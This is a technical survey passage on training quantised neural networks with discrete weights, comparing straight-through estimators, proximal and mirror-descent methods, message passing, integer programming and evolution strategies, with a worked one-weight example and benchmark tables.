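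They also studied how the smoothing should shrink across layers. If each layer uses a smoothed step, the network's output approaches that of the discrete network only if the smoothing shrinks in a coordinated way across layers. They proved that shrinking it faster in layers nearer the input is sufficient. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ternary weights and activations, the timing across layers was essential for training to converge, while the type of noise made little difference to accuracy.

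Le, Høier and colleagues (2021), in *AdaSTE*, deal with the vanishing slope directly. They compare the current w with the value it would take if the latent weight moved a short distance against the slope g, and divide by a step size b:

(tanh(kv) − tanh(k(v − b · g))) / b

As b approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary chain rule. In the running example, with v = −0.3, k = 10 and b = 0.1, it gives −0.59, while the chain rule gives −0.13. If g had the opposite sign and pushed the weight further from zero, the formula would give 0.05 instead of 0.13. It therefore strengthens slopes that pull a weight towards a flip, but not slopes that push it further into the flat part of the curve. Le and colleagues choose b separately for each weight as training proceeds.

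### The latent weight as a transformed coordinate

Ajanthan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Mirror Descent View for Neural Network Quantization*, keep the tanh curve but leave its slope out of the update. They treat w as the real parameter, bounded between −1 and +1, and v as the same parameter on a stretched scale:

v = (1/2k) · log((1 + w)/(1 − w))

As w approaches −1 or +1, v goes to minus or plus infinity, so no step in v can take w outside that range. Mirror descent measures the slope at w, subtracts η times that slope from v, and converts back with w = tanh(kv). This is the two-level scheme with tanh in place of the sign function. At v = −0.3 and k = 30, it updates the latent weight v using a slope of −1.3, whereas ordinary backpropagation would use −0.000002. On this account, the STE is a legitimate way to take steps in a transformed coordinate.

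The justification holds for a smooth, one-to-one curve, and the sign function is neither. Ajanthan and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss (one whose graph is a single bowl) and a sharpness capped at some maximum B, the average of all the weights visited approaches the best value in the whole interval. After t steps the error bound is proportional to √(B/t), so a sharper curve has a looser bound. Ajanthan and colleagues also object that ProxQuant's W penalty creates several local minima even for a convex loss, whereas mirror descent finds the global optimum. That is true, but in the running example the global optimum is 0.3, which is not an allowed value, and the penalty method's extra minima make its weights discrete. They give a separate condition for discreteness, that v must stay far enough from zero. At k = 30, w is within 0.01 of −1 or +1 only if v is at least 0.088 from zero.

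A version for more than two levels computes each weight as a blend of the levels, using softmax scores as the proportions. *Proximal Mean-field for Neural Network Quantization* (2018) had earlier trained such blends by alternating gradient steps with a projection.

Ajanthan and colleagues binarised every trainable parameter of an 18-layer image classifier and measured its accuracy on three collections of photographs:

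| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.84% | 76.31% | 58.35% |
| *BinaryConnect* | 91.64% | 72.14% | 49.65% |
| ProxQuant | 90.76% | 65.13% | 44.32% |
| Ordinary gradient descent through tanh | 93.27% | 71.46% | 51.43% |
| Mirror descent with tanh | 93.18% | 72.18% | 52.32% |

Both tanh methods clearly beat *BinaryConnect* on two of the three datasets. Most of the gain seems to come from the gradual sharpening, because leaving the slope of tanh in the update changes accuracy by less than a percentage point. ProxQuant does badly here partly because Bai and colleagues designed it to leave some layers in full precision. With those layers returned to full precision, it reached 92.32 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

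### The two-level scheme as dual averaging

Bai and colleagues also noticed that the two-level scheme has exactly the same updates as dual averaging, an older method for convex problems with constraints. The usual way to handle a constraint is to take a step, move to the nearest allowed point, and start the next step from there. Dual averaging instead keeps a running total of all past steps and works out the current point from that total each time:

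v = v₀ − (sum of all η · g so far), w = the allowed point nearest to v

The latent weight is this running total. The standard proofs for dual averaging require the set of allowed points to be convex, meaning that every point between two allowed points is also allowed. The set {−1, +1} is not convex, so the match with dual averaging explains the form of the two-level scheme but does not prove that it works.

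Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect*, took the connection further. They showed that several methods differ only in where they measure the slope and which number they update:

| Method | Slope measured at | Step starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision training, rounded at the end | continuous weight | continuous weight |
| *BinaryConnect* | quantised weight | continuous weight |
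| ProxQuant | quantised weight | quantised weight |
| *BinaryConnect* reversed | continuous weight | quantised weight |

"Quantised" here includes weights that a soft quantiser has moved only part of the way to an allowed value. ProxConnect is *BinaryConnect* with such a soft quantiser. The theory also determines how the quantiser must sharpen. *Understanding Neural Network Binarization with Forward and Backward Proximal Quantizers* (2024) gives its strength at each step as 1 plus the sum of all earlier learning rates, so the strength rises linearly when the learning rate is constant. Bai and colleagues had used a linear schedule in practice, although their proof assumed a fixed strength.

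Sharpening the quantiser matters for convergence. For the loss ½w², Bai and colleagues proved that an update at the latent weight can oscillate forever if the soft quantiser is fixed. Dockhorn and colleagues showed that the same update converges if the quantiser keeps sharpening and the learning rate shrinks. However, it converges to the real-valued minimum, 0, which is not one of the allowed values.

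Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a 20-layer network, and those on ImageNet an 18-layer one. For ProxConnect on ImageNet, the table gives the better of two settings:

| Task | *BinaryConnect* | ProxQuant | ProxConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, binary, from a trained network | 90.31% | 89.94% | 90.31% |
| CIFAR-10, binary, from scratch | 87.51% | 81.59% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ternary, from scratch | 27.10% | 47.98% | 84.09% |
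| ImageNet, from a trained network | 65.84% | not tested | 65.70% |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 63.79% | not tested | 63.89% |

ProxQuant lost more than eight points when it did not start from a trained network. This may be because random starting weights lie close to zero, and the W penalty begins to separate positive from negative weights before the slopes can correct their signs. The ternary result for *BinaryConnect* is weaker evidence about the STE, because its levels were fixed at −1, 0 and +1. Any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 became zero, and most weights in such networks are small. In later experiments with levels fitted to the weights, the STE reached about 91 per cent on a ternary network of the same depth.

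### A convex penalty

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran those later experiments in *PARQ*, where they looked for a penalty without the hill in the middle of the W. Their penalty is convex and consists of straight pieces that get steeper away from zero, with a kink at each allowed value. A kink can hold a weight in place for a whole range of loss slopes, whereas a straight piece can do so only when the slope of the loss matches one exact number. Weights therefore tend to collect at the kinks.

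For the levels −1, 0 and +1, the penalty is a · |w| up to |w| = 1 and infinite beyond that. If 0 were also allowed in the running example, increasing the penalty would move the minimum from 0.3 towards 0, where it would stay once λa reached 0.3. Zero is the best of the three levels, with a loss of 0.045. But a convex penalty that treats positive and negative weights alike can only pull a weight towards zero. If the target were 0.7, the best level would be +1, with a loss of 0.045, but increasing the penalty would still move the weight to 0, where the loss is 0.245.

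With only the levels −1 and +1, the penalty is flat between them, so it just keeps the weight in that range and the minimum stays at 0.3. No symmetric convex penalty can change this, because such a penalty is never larger at 0.3 than at +1. *Quantization through Piecewise-Affine Regularization* (2025) drops the convexity requirement, and its wider family of penalties includes the W-shaped penalty.

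To minimise the penalised loss, Jin and colleagues use an algorithm that is essentially ProxConnect, although they derived it differently:

v ← v − η · g, w = prox(v)

Here g is the gradient at w, and prox is the proximal step for the penalty multiplied by λ and by the sum of all learning rates so far. Using only the current learning rate, as ProxQuant does, would make the quantising effect weaken as that rate falls.

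The graph of this soft quantiser has flat steps at the allowed values, joined by slanted pieces. When the graph is plotted against v divided by the sum of the learning rates, the flat steps keep their width while the slanted pieces shrink, so it approaches a staircase. This staircase is the ordinary hard quantiser, and using it in the algorithm gives the two-level scheme with the STE. In this sense, the STE is the limiting case of a proximal method.

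Their main theorem concerns the last weights that training reaches. If the loss on each example is convex, the penalised loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, and training starts at a distance R from the nearest minimum, then with learning rates proportional to 1/√t the expected excess over the minimum after t steps is at most

G · R · (2 + 1.5 ln t)/√t

After a million steps, this is about 0.023 times G · R. Earlier results, including that of Dockhorn and colleagues for convex penalties, applied to the average of the weights over all steps. They are of little use here because an average of discrete weights is usually not discrete.

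The theorem still does not guarantee discrete weights. For one binary weight, prox clips v to the range from −1 to +1, so training on the running example is ordinary gradient descent and ends at 0.3. The rescaled latent weight, v divided by the sum of the learning rates, shrinks to zero, which is where the staircase jumps.

The practical version, PARQ, departs from the theorem so that the weights end up discrete. It refits the allowed values to the latent weights at every step and steepens the slanted pieces on a separate schedule until they are vertical. For the binary running example, this means w = clip(ρ · v, −1, +1) with a rising slope ρ. At a learning rate of 0.01, w stays at 0.3 until ρ passes 200. After that, each step overshoots, and w ends up flipping between −1 and +1 as in the two-level scheme.

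### Accuracy and the cost of a schedule

Jin and colleagues compared PARQ with the STE and with BinaryRelax, an earlier method that blends each latent weight with its rounded value and gradually gives the rounded value more influence. They trained six image classifiers at five levels of precision, three times each. These are the average accuracies with 1-bit weights:

| Network and data | Full precision | STE | BinaryRelax | PARQ |
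|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.82% | 89.56% | 89.98% | 90.48% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.08% | 91.55% | 91.75% | 91.34% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.60% | 66.17% | 66.14% | 66.71% |
| DeiT-Ti, ImageNet | 71.91% | 51.62% | 52.62% | 52.51% |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 79.80% | 70.07% | 70.69% | 71.06% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.73% | 78.79% | 79.02% | 79.35% |

PARQ beat the STE in 24 of the 30 combinations of network and precision, tied in one and lost in five. Its average lead was about 0.6 points at 1 bit but only 0.04 points at 4 bits. Against BinaryRelax, which is not based on a convex penalty, PARQ won 17 comparisons and lost 13. So gradual tightening helps a little when the grid is very coarse, but these results don't clearly show that convexity adds to the benefit.

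The drawback is that researchers have to choose the schedule. Bai and colleagues used validation data to tune how fast λ rises for their language models, and Ajanthan and colleagues did the same for the sharpness of their curves. Dockhorn and colleagues found that ProxQuant was quite sensitive to the starting strength of its quantiser, while ProxConnect was stable. Each group tuned and tested its own method, so leads of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret. ProxQuant beat *BinaryConnect* in its developers' image tests but did worse than it in most of the later binary comparisons.

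PARQ's training curves show why the final accuracies are so close. On a small image Transformer with 2-bit weights, the loss at first followed the full-precision loss, because the quantiser was still close to the identity function. The loss rose when the slanted pieces steepened, and then closely followed the STE's.

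## Searching discrete weights without gradient steps

The methods so far all take gradient steps on a continuous quantity. But choosing the best of a finite number of weight settings is a discrete problem, and mathematicians have long had methods for such problems. Researchers have trained neural networks with message passing, optimal control, integer programming and evolution strategies, hoping to avoid latent weights, substitute gradients or both. Several of these methods still keep a continuous number for each weight.

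### Message passing

Belief propagation estimates how often each weight is +1 among all the weight settings that fit the data. Counting those settings directly would take exponential time, so the algorithm passes estimates, called messages, back and forth between training examples and weights. An example's message to a weight is the probability that the network gets the example right if the weight is +1, divided by the probability that it does if the weight is −1. Both probabilities are calculated by treating the other weights as independent random draws at their current odds. Multiplying the messages from all the examples gives the weight's new odds. The odds sent back to an example leave out that example's own message to avoid counting it twice.

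Suppose a neuron has three weights, each equally likely at first to be +1 or −1, and must produce a positive total for the patterns (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1). The first pattern gives a positive total with probability 3/4 if the first weight is +1 and 1/4 if it is −1, so its message to that weight is 3 to 1 in favour of +1. The second pattern sends the same message, making the combined odds 9 to 1. Another round of messages raises them to 49 to 1. These odds favour the correct value, since the first weight is +1 in both settings that fit the patterns, (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1).

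The other two weights never move from even odds, since each is +1 in one solution and −1 in the other. Choosing them separately could give (+1, +1, +1), which fails on the second pattern. Reinforcement solves this by adding a bias towards each weight's more probable value and strengthening it until every weight is nearly certain. A tiny initial preference is enough to break the tie. A related algorithm, max-sum, passes on the best score achievable with each value instead of the odds, so it looks for a single best setting.

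Belief propagation's estimates are exact only if the links between examples and weights form no loops, and in a neural network they form many. The method still works very well on single binary neurons with random patterns, and the integer learning rule of Baldassi and colleagues is a simplified version of it.

Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation*, extended the approach to networks with several layers of binary weights and binary activations. The sign function needs no substitute slope here, because the probability that a random sum is positive changes smoothly with the sum's mean. A forward pass carries means and variances through the layers, and a backward pass returns the messages. They ran one round on each small batch of data and used the resulting odds as the starting odds for the next batch. If h is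 half the logarithm of a weight's odds of being +1, and H is the total message from the batch, the update is

h ← ρ · (h + H)

where ρ is close to 1 and controls how fast old data fades. In the running example, if each value's probability is proportional to exp(−loss), H is half the difference between the two losses, or 0.3. With ρ = 1, each pass adds 0.3 to h, so +1 soon becomes practically certain. The weight settles at the better value because the message compares the actual losses at −1 and +1.

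The number h closely resembles a latent weight with weight decay. It shrinks slightly at each step and accumulates evidence, and its sign gives the discrete weight. Message passing therefore needs no substitute gradient, but it still keeps a continuous copy of each weight.

Lucibello and colleagues compared two versions of message passing with BinaryNet, which uses latent weights and the STE. The table gives test errors for networks with two hidden layers of 501 units:

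| Data | BinaryNet | Belief propagation | Mean-field version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 12.0% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 59.0% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

The methods are about equally accurate, but they do poorly on photographs compared with convolutional networks with binary weights, which have error rates below 10 per cent. Message passing did better than BinaryNet when up to 90 per cent of the connections were missing, consistent with its record on sparsely connected problems. It also forgot less when a network learned six scrambled versions of the digit task in turn. That network had two layers of 2,001 units and about 5.6 million weights.

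Computing time grows with network size at the same rate as for backpropagation, though generally with a larger constant factor. The main restriction is that the equations covered only fully connected layers, without convolutions, biases or the normalisation layers that most modern networks rely on.

### Optimal control

Li and Hao treat the layers of a network as successive moments in time and the weights as the controls that steer the data towards the right output. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix θ, they define the Hamiltonian

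H = p · θx

where p is minus the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A larger H means that the output lies further in the direction that should reduce the loss. Training repeats three steps: run the network forward to get every x, run backward to get every p, then choose the allowed weights that maximise H in each layer, summed over the examples.

The last step can be solved one weight at a time, without searching all 2^N settings, because H is a sum of terms Mθ, one for each weight. The best binary value for each weight is therefore the sign of its M. M is the layer's input times p, which equals minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The method therefore uses the same information as backpropagation, although it never takes a small step in the weights.

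Changing all the weights at once can raise the loss. Li and Hao prove that the loss falls by at least the gain in H minus a term that grows with the square of the changes. They therefore add a penalty ρ for changing weights, so a weight flips only if |M| is at least 2ρ and M has the opposite sign to the weight. They also average M over batches. The resulting flipping rule is the same as Bop, which Helwegen and colleagues published a year later, except for how the threshold is set.

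The method is based on Pontryagin's maximum principle, under which the best weights maximise the Hamiltonian, H, in every layer. The principle requires the set of outputs a layer can produce to be convex, which is not true for binary weights. In the running example, the slope at w = +1 is 0.7, so H is −0.7w, which is largest at w = −1 even though +1 is the best setting. Without a threshold, the weight flips at every step, but a suitable threshold makes it settle at +1, as with Bop.

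In their experiments, Li and Hao set the threshold for each layer at half the largest |M| among the weights whose sign disagrees with M. At least one weight then flips whenever any disagreement remains, so the running example would never settle. They averaged M over more steps as training went on, which makes flips rarer. They give an informal convergence argument for a simple regression problem and leave the general case open.

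The largest test was a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional and three fully connected layers. Training was about as fast as ordinary gradient descent and reached a very low training loss, but the test error was higher than *BinaryConnect*'s, probably because of overfitting. In the ternary version, a tiny penalty on nonzero weights left only about 0.9 per cent of the network's weights nonzero, with an error close to the binary network's. Simply thresholding *BinaryConnect*'s weights did not produce networks this sparse.

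### Integer programming

Integer programming means finding the whole-number values that minimise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. To train a binary network this way, one writes each weight as a variable with two allowed values and adds a variable for each unit's output on each training example. Inequalities then force each output to be +1 exactly when the unit's weighted sum is positive.

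Solvers use branch and bound. They first let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the loss. They then split the problem in two by fixing one variable at each of its two values, and repeat. If the bound for a branch is above the loss of a solution already found, the solver can discard that branch without searching it. When no branches are left, the best solution found is optimal. If the solver stops early, the gap between the loss of its best solution and the lowest remaining bound limits how much better any other setting could be. None of the other training methods gives this guarantee.

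How much the solver has to search depends on how the problem is written. In the running example, the loss can again be replaced by 0.545 − 0.3w. If w may take any value from −1 to +1, the minimum is 0.245, at w = +1. That value is allowed, so the first bound is enough to prove it optimal. With the original formula ½(w − 0.3)², the minimum over the same range is 0, at w = 0.3, which is not allowed, so the solver has to split the problem and check both values.

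*Training Binarized Neural Networks Using MIP and CP* (Toro Icarte et al., 2019) combines integer programming with constraint programming, a related search method that rules out values by logical deduction. Among the weights that fit the training data, the method chooses those that optimise a second quantity meant to predict performance on new data. When trained on small sets of handwritten digits, the resulting networks classified new images more accurately than networks trained by gradient descent. The solver's certificate of optimality covers only the stated objective and does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

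The size of the mixed integer program limits the method. Beyond the first layer, the inputs to a unit are variables too, so every weight needs a separate product variable for every example. With 60,000 images, a single layer of 100 by 100 weights would need 600 million product variables. The problem is also NP-hard, so the search can take exponential time even when the program fits in memory. *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming* (Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith, 2023) splits the data into batches to use more of it, but proving that weights are optimal for each batch does not prove that the final weights are optimal for the whole data set.

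### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy tries several random changes to all the weights, measures the loss after each, and moves the weights towards the changes that gave lower losses. It needs only forward passes, so it works even when the loss has flat steps and jumps. In the running example, comparing the losses at the two allowed values shows which is better. With millions of weights, however, each evaluation gives only one number for the combined effect of all the changes.

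Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting noise for a locally linear loss. For an m by n weight matrix and N random directions, each tried forwards and backwards, the average squared error of the estimated gradient is about mn/N times the squared length of the true gradient. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore needs about 17 million directions to bring the error down to the size of the true gradient.

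Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made very large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Each population member gets the product of two random vectors instead of a full random matrix. For the matrix above, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 17 million, and all the members can share the main matrix multiplication. Billion-parameter models trained about a hundred times faster than with full random matrices. Kaya and Hashemi show that using two vectors adds only 0.098 per cent to the squared error for a matrix of this size.

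Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch using only integers. It has about 4.9 million weights, each a whole number from −127 to 127, and no activation functions, because clipping sums to the allowed range already makes the network nonlinear. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw many random changes and try each one in both directions.
2. Record only which direction did better, as +1, −1 or 0 for a tie.
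3. For each weight, add up the random changes multiplied by these results.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, move the weight by one in that direction.

The threshold determines the share of weights that change, which falls from nearly all at the start to about 6 per cent after 1,000 steps. The method stores no latent weights, momentum or rounding errors. It doesn't need them because each step already averages over the whole population, which helps in the same way that larger batches helped stochastic rounding.

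With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a full-precision Transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. With a population of 2, it did far worse. The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The two models also had different architectures, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual choice for language models. The result shows that training without latent weights or gradients is possible, but not that it is efficient. The model's weights had 255 levels, far more than binary or ternary weights have.

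### Adapting quantised language models

Evolution strategies look more practical for adapting a model that has been trained and quantised. Backpropagation needs memory for activations and gradients, while forward passes need little memory beyond the model itself. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *QuZO*, adapted the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 with low-precision forward passes and used 2.94 times less memory than quantised training with gradients. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2025) adapts a 2-bit model with 13 billion parameters, but it changes only the continuous scales that multiply the weights, so it does not search the discrete weights themselves.

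Changing the discrete weights brings back the problem of vanishing updates. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, carry the rounding error e forward to the next step:

u = α · ĝ + γ · e, then w ← w + round(u), then e ← u − round(u)

Here ĝ is the estimated direction of improvement, α is the learning rate and γ is a decay factor. If γ is 1 and no weight reaches the end of its range, w + e follows ordinary gradient steps exactly. The sum w + e is a latent weight, as in Bonin's error diffusion.

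Storing e at 16 bits would take more memory than the 4-bit weights. Xu and colleagues instead store the random seeds and scores from the last 50 steps, which take a few kilobytes, and recompute e whenever they need it. Fifty steps are enough because they set γ to 0.9, so older errors have almost no effect. But with this decay and no noise, a constant step can build up to only ten times its size, so a weight never moves if its steps are smaller than a twentieth of the gap between levels.

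They tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The models had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Before | QuZO | Recomputed error | Stored error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 4-bit weights | 3.50 | 5.25 | 16.00 | 18.05 |
| 1.5 billion, 8-bit weights | 4.20 | 4.50 | 26.35 | 22.10 |
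| 3 billion, 4-bit weights | 2.80 | 14.25 | 31.85 | 33.50 |
| 3 billion, 8-bit weights | 4.50 | 15.85 | 37.40 | 33.30 |
| 3 billion, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.20 | 10.75 | 21.35 | 31.70 |

Carrying the error forward helped in every case. Recomputing the error usually worked about as well as storing it, and was clearly worse only in the last row. The experiments cover one narrow task and include no comparison with latent-weight training.

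Sarkar and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 8-bit weights, to imitate its full-precision original on mathematics problems. The quantised model solved none of the test problems before this training and some of them afterwards. They used Adam, which keeps two 16-bit running averages for each weight, and these together take four times as much memory as the 8-bit weights.

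Other methods test discrete changes to the weights. *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) makes copies of one layer at a time and changes a random share of the weights in each copy. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses gradients to propose changes to 4-bit weights, then measures the loss for each proposal to choose among them. Measuring the loss avoids relying on a slope to predict the effect of a large jump, but the method needs both backpropagation and extra forward passes.

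### Why large models still use latent weights

One backward pass gives a slope for every weight, however many there are, and works with almost any kind of layer, so the two-level scheme remains the standard way to train large discrete models from scratch. EGGROLL needed 180 times the computation of its baseline for a model about 400 times smaller than the two-billion-parameter BitNet. A larger model would make the evolution strategy's estimates even noisier.

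Adapting an existing model differs from training one from scratch because the weights already work and memory is often scarcer than computing time. Evolution strategies can now adapt discrete models with billions of weights, so the two-level scheme is no longer the only option at that scale. But gradient-based methods are also starting to use less memory. Nikdan and colleagues store the rounding error in the momentum buffer that the optimiser already keeps, which removes the need for a high-precision copy of the weights without adding other storage.

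## Whether the substitute gradient leads downhill

The two-level scheme moves each latent weight using a slope measured at the discrete weight. With an ordinary gradient, a small enough step lowers the loss unless the slope is zero. This isn't true of a substitute gradient, because a small step in a latent weight usually leaves the loss unchanged and occasionally flips the discrete weight. In the one-weight example, some flips lower the loss and others raise it.

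### Oscillation

In the example, the discrete weight flips to +1 on step 24. Training then continues like this:

| Step | Latent weight before | Discrete weight used | Slope | Loss | Latent weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.012 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 26 | 0.005 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.245 | −0.002 |
| 27 | −0.002 | −1 | −1.3 | 0.845 | 0.011 |
| 28 | 0.011 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.004 |
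| 29 | 0.004 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.245 | −0.003 |
| 30 | −0.003 | −1 | −1.3 | 0.845 | 0.010 |

The sequence repeats every 20 steps, and the weight is at +1 for 13 of them, the 65 per cent share mentioned earlier. In each cycle, 7 steps lower the loss, 7 raise it by the same amount and 6 leave it unchanged. The loss averages 0.455, nearly twice what it would be if the weight stayed at +1.

Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) analysed almost the same example on a finer grid in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*. They found that a lower learning rate keeps the latent weight closer to the threshold but does not make the flips less frequent. At a tenth of the learning rate, the weight in the running example still spends 65 per cent of its steps at +1.

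A lower learning rate can still help late in training, because it delays the next flip. If the rate drops to a hundredth of its previous value when the latent weight is at 0.012, the weight stays at +1 for about another 170 steps, and it keeps that value if training ends within that time. The same cut made while the weight is at −1 would hold it there for a while. Lower rates also stop noisy slopes from flipping weights whose latent values are far from a threshold.

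Nagel and colleagues found the same behaviour in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights. About 5 per cent of the weights were still oscillating when training ended. The oscillations lowered accuracy partly through the normalisation layers, which keep running averages of each layer's outputs for later use. The flips changed the outputs so much that these averages were wrong for the final weights. Recomputing them raised accuracy on ImageNet from 64.97 to 69.50 per cent. ResNet18 gained less than a tenth of a point from the same correction, because each of its outputs is a sum over many more weights, so the flips partly cancel.

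The rest of the damage was in the weights themselves. Nagel and colleagues took the trained network and chose new values for the oscillating weights only, each from the two values it had been alternating between:

| Values of the oscillating weights | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As training left them | 1.3566 | 69.50% |
| Random draws, average | 1.3547 | 69.58% |
| Random draws, best | 1.3391 | 69.85% |
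| Chosen by optimisation | 1.3070 | 70.12% |

In the random draws, the probability of each value matched the share of time the weight had spent at it. The final values from training were no better than an average draw, so the updates had stopped improving these weights, although better settings were close by.

### Freezing and dampening

One remedy is to freeze a weight when it reverses direction more often than a set threshold. Nagel and colleagues freeze it at the discrete value nearest its recent average. In the running example that average is 0.3, so the weight freezes at +1. For a single weight, this gives the same result as rounding the real-valued optimum. In a network it can do better than rounding all the weights at once, because the weights that aren't yet frozen keep training and can compensate. Freezing raised MobileNetV2's accuracy to 70.33 per cent when the threshold was tightened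 gradually. With a strict threshold from the start, too many weights froze early and accuracy was only 69.18 per cent.

Their other remedy, dampening, adds a penalty λ(v − w)² that pulls the latent weight v towards its current discrete value w. In the running example, the slope used for the update becomes

(w − 0.3) + 2λ(v − w)

If 2λ is below 0.7, the weight still oscillates. If it is above 1.3, a weight that starts at −1 stays there. Between these values, the weight settles at +1. The threshold in Bop has the same limits. At 2λ = 1, the formula simplifies to v − 0.3, which is the ordinary slope at the latent weight, so dampening at that strength is the same as training a real-valued weight and rounding it at the end.

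On MobileNetV2, a dampening penalty that grew during training gave 70.37 per cent accuracy, while a strong constant penalty gave 68.57 per cent because it also prevented useful flips. Dampening made training about a third longer, whereas freezing added almost no time.

Others think oscillation has a use. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, split the slope for linear models into a full-precision part and a part that causes oscillation. For the running example the split is

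w − 0.3 = (v − 0.3) + (w − v)

The last term pushes the latent weight towards the threshold, and dampening subtracts a multiple of that term. Wenshøj and colleagues instead add a penalty that induces oscillations. On two image classifiers, this matched training with the quantiser in the loop at 3 bits and above, and it kept accuracy close to full precision when they ran the model with more bits than it had trained for. Nagel and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the best single model at a fixed precision. Oscillations that harm a network built for one precision may help a network that must work at several.

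### A proof for discrete activations

Proving that a substitute gradient leads downhill requires a true slope to compare it with. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting that has one, a network with discrete activations and real-valued weights. The input is several patches of Gaussian random numbers. The first layer multiplies each patch by the same list of weights, called a filter, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs. A "teacher" network of the same shape supplies the correct answers, and the loss is half the squared error.

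For any one input, this loss is a step function of the filter, so backpropagation gives a slope of zero. But the loss averaged over all possible inputs is smooth, because turning the filter slightly changes the output for only a small share of inputs, and that share varies gradually with the angle. This expected loss has a real gradient, although backpropagation cannot compute it.

Yin and colleagues compared three substitutes for the slope of the step function:

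- The identity substitute is 1 everywhere.
- The ReLU substitute is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.
- The clipped ReLU substitute is 1 for sums between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

They proved that with ReLU or clipped ReLU, the average substitute gradient never points more than 90 degrees away from the true one. It also shrinks to zero wherever the true gradient does, which matters because a long step in a roughly correct direction can overshoot. If the learning rate is small enough and the filter does not shrink towards zero, these two properties ensure that every step lowers the expected loss. Training then converges to a local minimum or a saddle point, which need not be the best solution.

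The identity substitute also stays within 90 degrees of the true gradient, but it may not be zero at a minimum. The small model studied in the theory has a poor local minimum where the filter points in exactly the opposite direction to the teacher's. The identity's average gradient is generally not zero there, and the loss can start to rise again nearby. The average gradient is zero at the best solution, where the network matches the teacher, so in this model the instability affects only the poor minimum, which one would want to leave anyway.

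Deeper networks had the problem at good solutions too. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with quantised activations and real-valued weights:

| Substitute slope | 2-bit activations | 4-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 46.52% | 54.16% |
| ReLU | 48.05% | 86.59% |
| Clipped ReLU | 88.39% | 91.24% |

They then took the 4-bit networks trained with ReLU and clipped ReLU and continued training them with the identity at a learning rate of 0.00001. The loss rose substantially within 20 passes through the data, and at normal learning rates the networks ended up at much worse solutions. The identity therefore failed to find the good solutions and also moved away from them when training started there.

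The proof does not apply to discrete weights. When the activations are discrete, more data smooths the loss because each input crosses its threshold at a different filter setting. But a discrete weight flips at the same latent value for every input, so in the running example, averaging over more data would leave the jump at v = 0 where it is. The proof also covers only one layer of thresholds, so it does not resolve the concern that Bengio and colleagues raised about slopes that pass through several.

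### A plateau, then a sharp drop

In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) described the whole course of training for a model with discrete weights. Their linear model multiplies each input by a quantised weight and adds up the products. The correct answers come from a linear formula with fixed true weights, plus noise. The model is trained with the STE on each example once.

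Individual latent weights move erratically, but the randomness averages out when there are very many of them. Two quantities then describe the state of training: how closely the latent weights line up with the true weights, and their average squared size. Ichikawa and colleagues proved that, as the number of weights grows, both quantities follow a deterministic differential equation. The proof assumes that the part of the latent weights unrelated to the true weights behaves like Gaussian noise. Simulations with 900 weights closely matched the equation.

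The error on new data plateaus at first, then drops sharply and levels off. The length of the plateau depends on the number of bits and on the quantisation range, the size of the largest weight the grid can represent. With 3-bit weights, a range of 0.25 made learning slow and left a high final error, while moderate and large ranges made the error drop sooner. Similarly, the loss in the running example stays constant for 23 steps while the latent weight moves to zero. A flat loss early in training therefore does not mean that the updates are useless.

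Ichikawa and colleagues also calculated where the error levels off. In the simplest case, the inputs are not quantised, all the true weights are equal and the learning rate approaches zero. The squared error caused by quantising the weights is then

Δ² · p · (1 − p)

where Δ is the gap between neighbouring levels and p is the target's position in that gap, from 0 at the lower level to 1 at the upper. In the running example Δ is 2 and p is 0.65, which gives 0.91. The loss is half the squared error, or 0.455, the same as the average found above.

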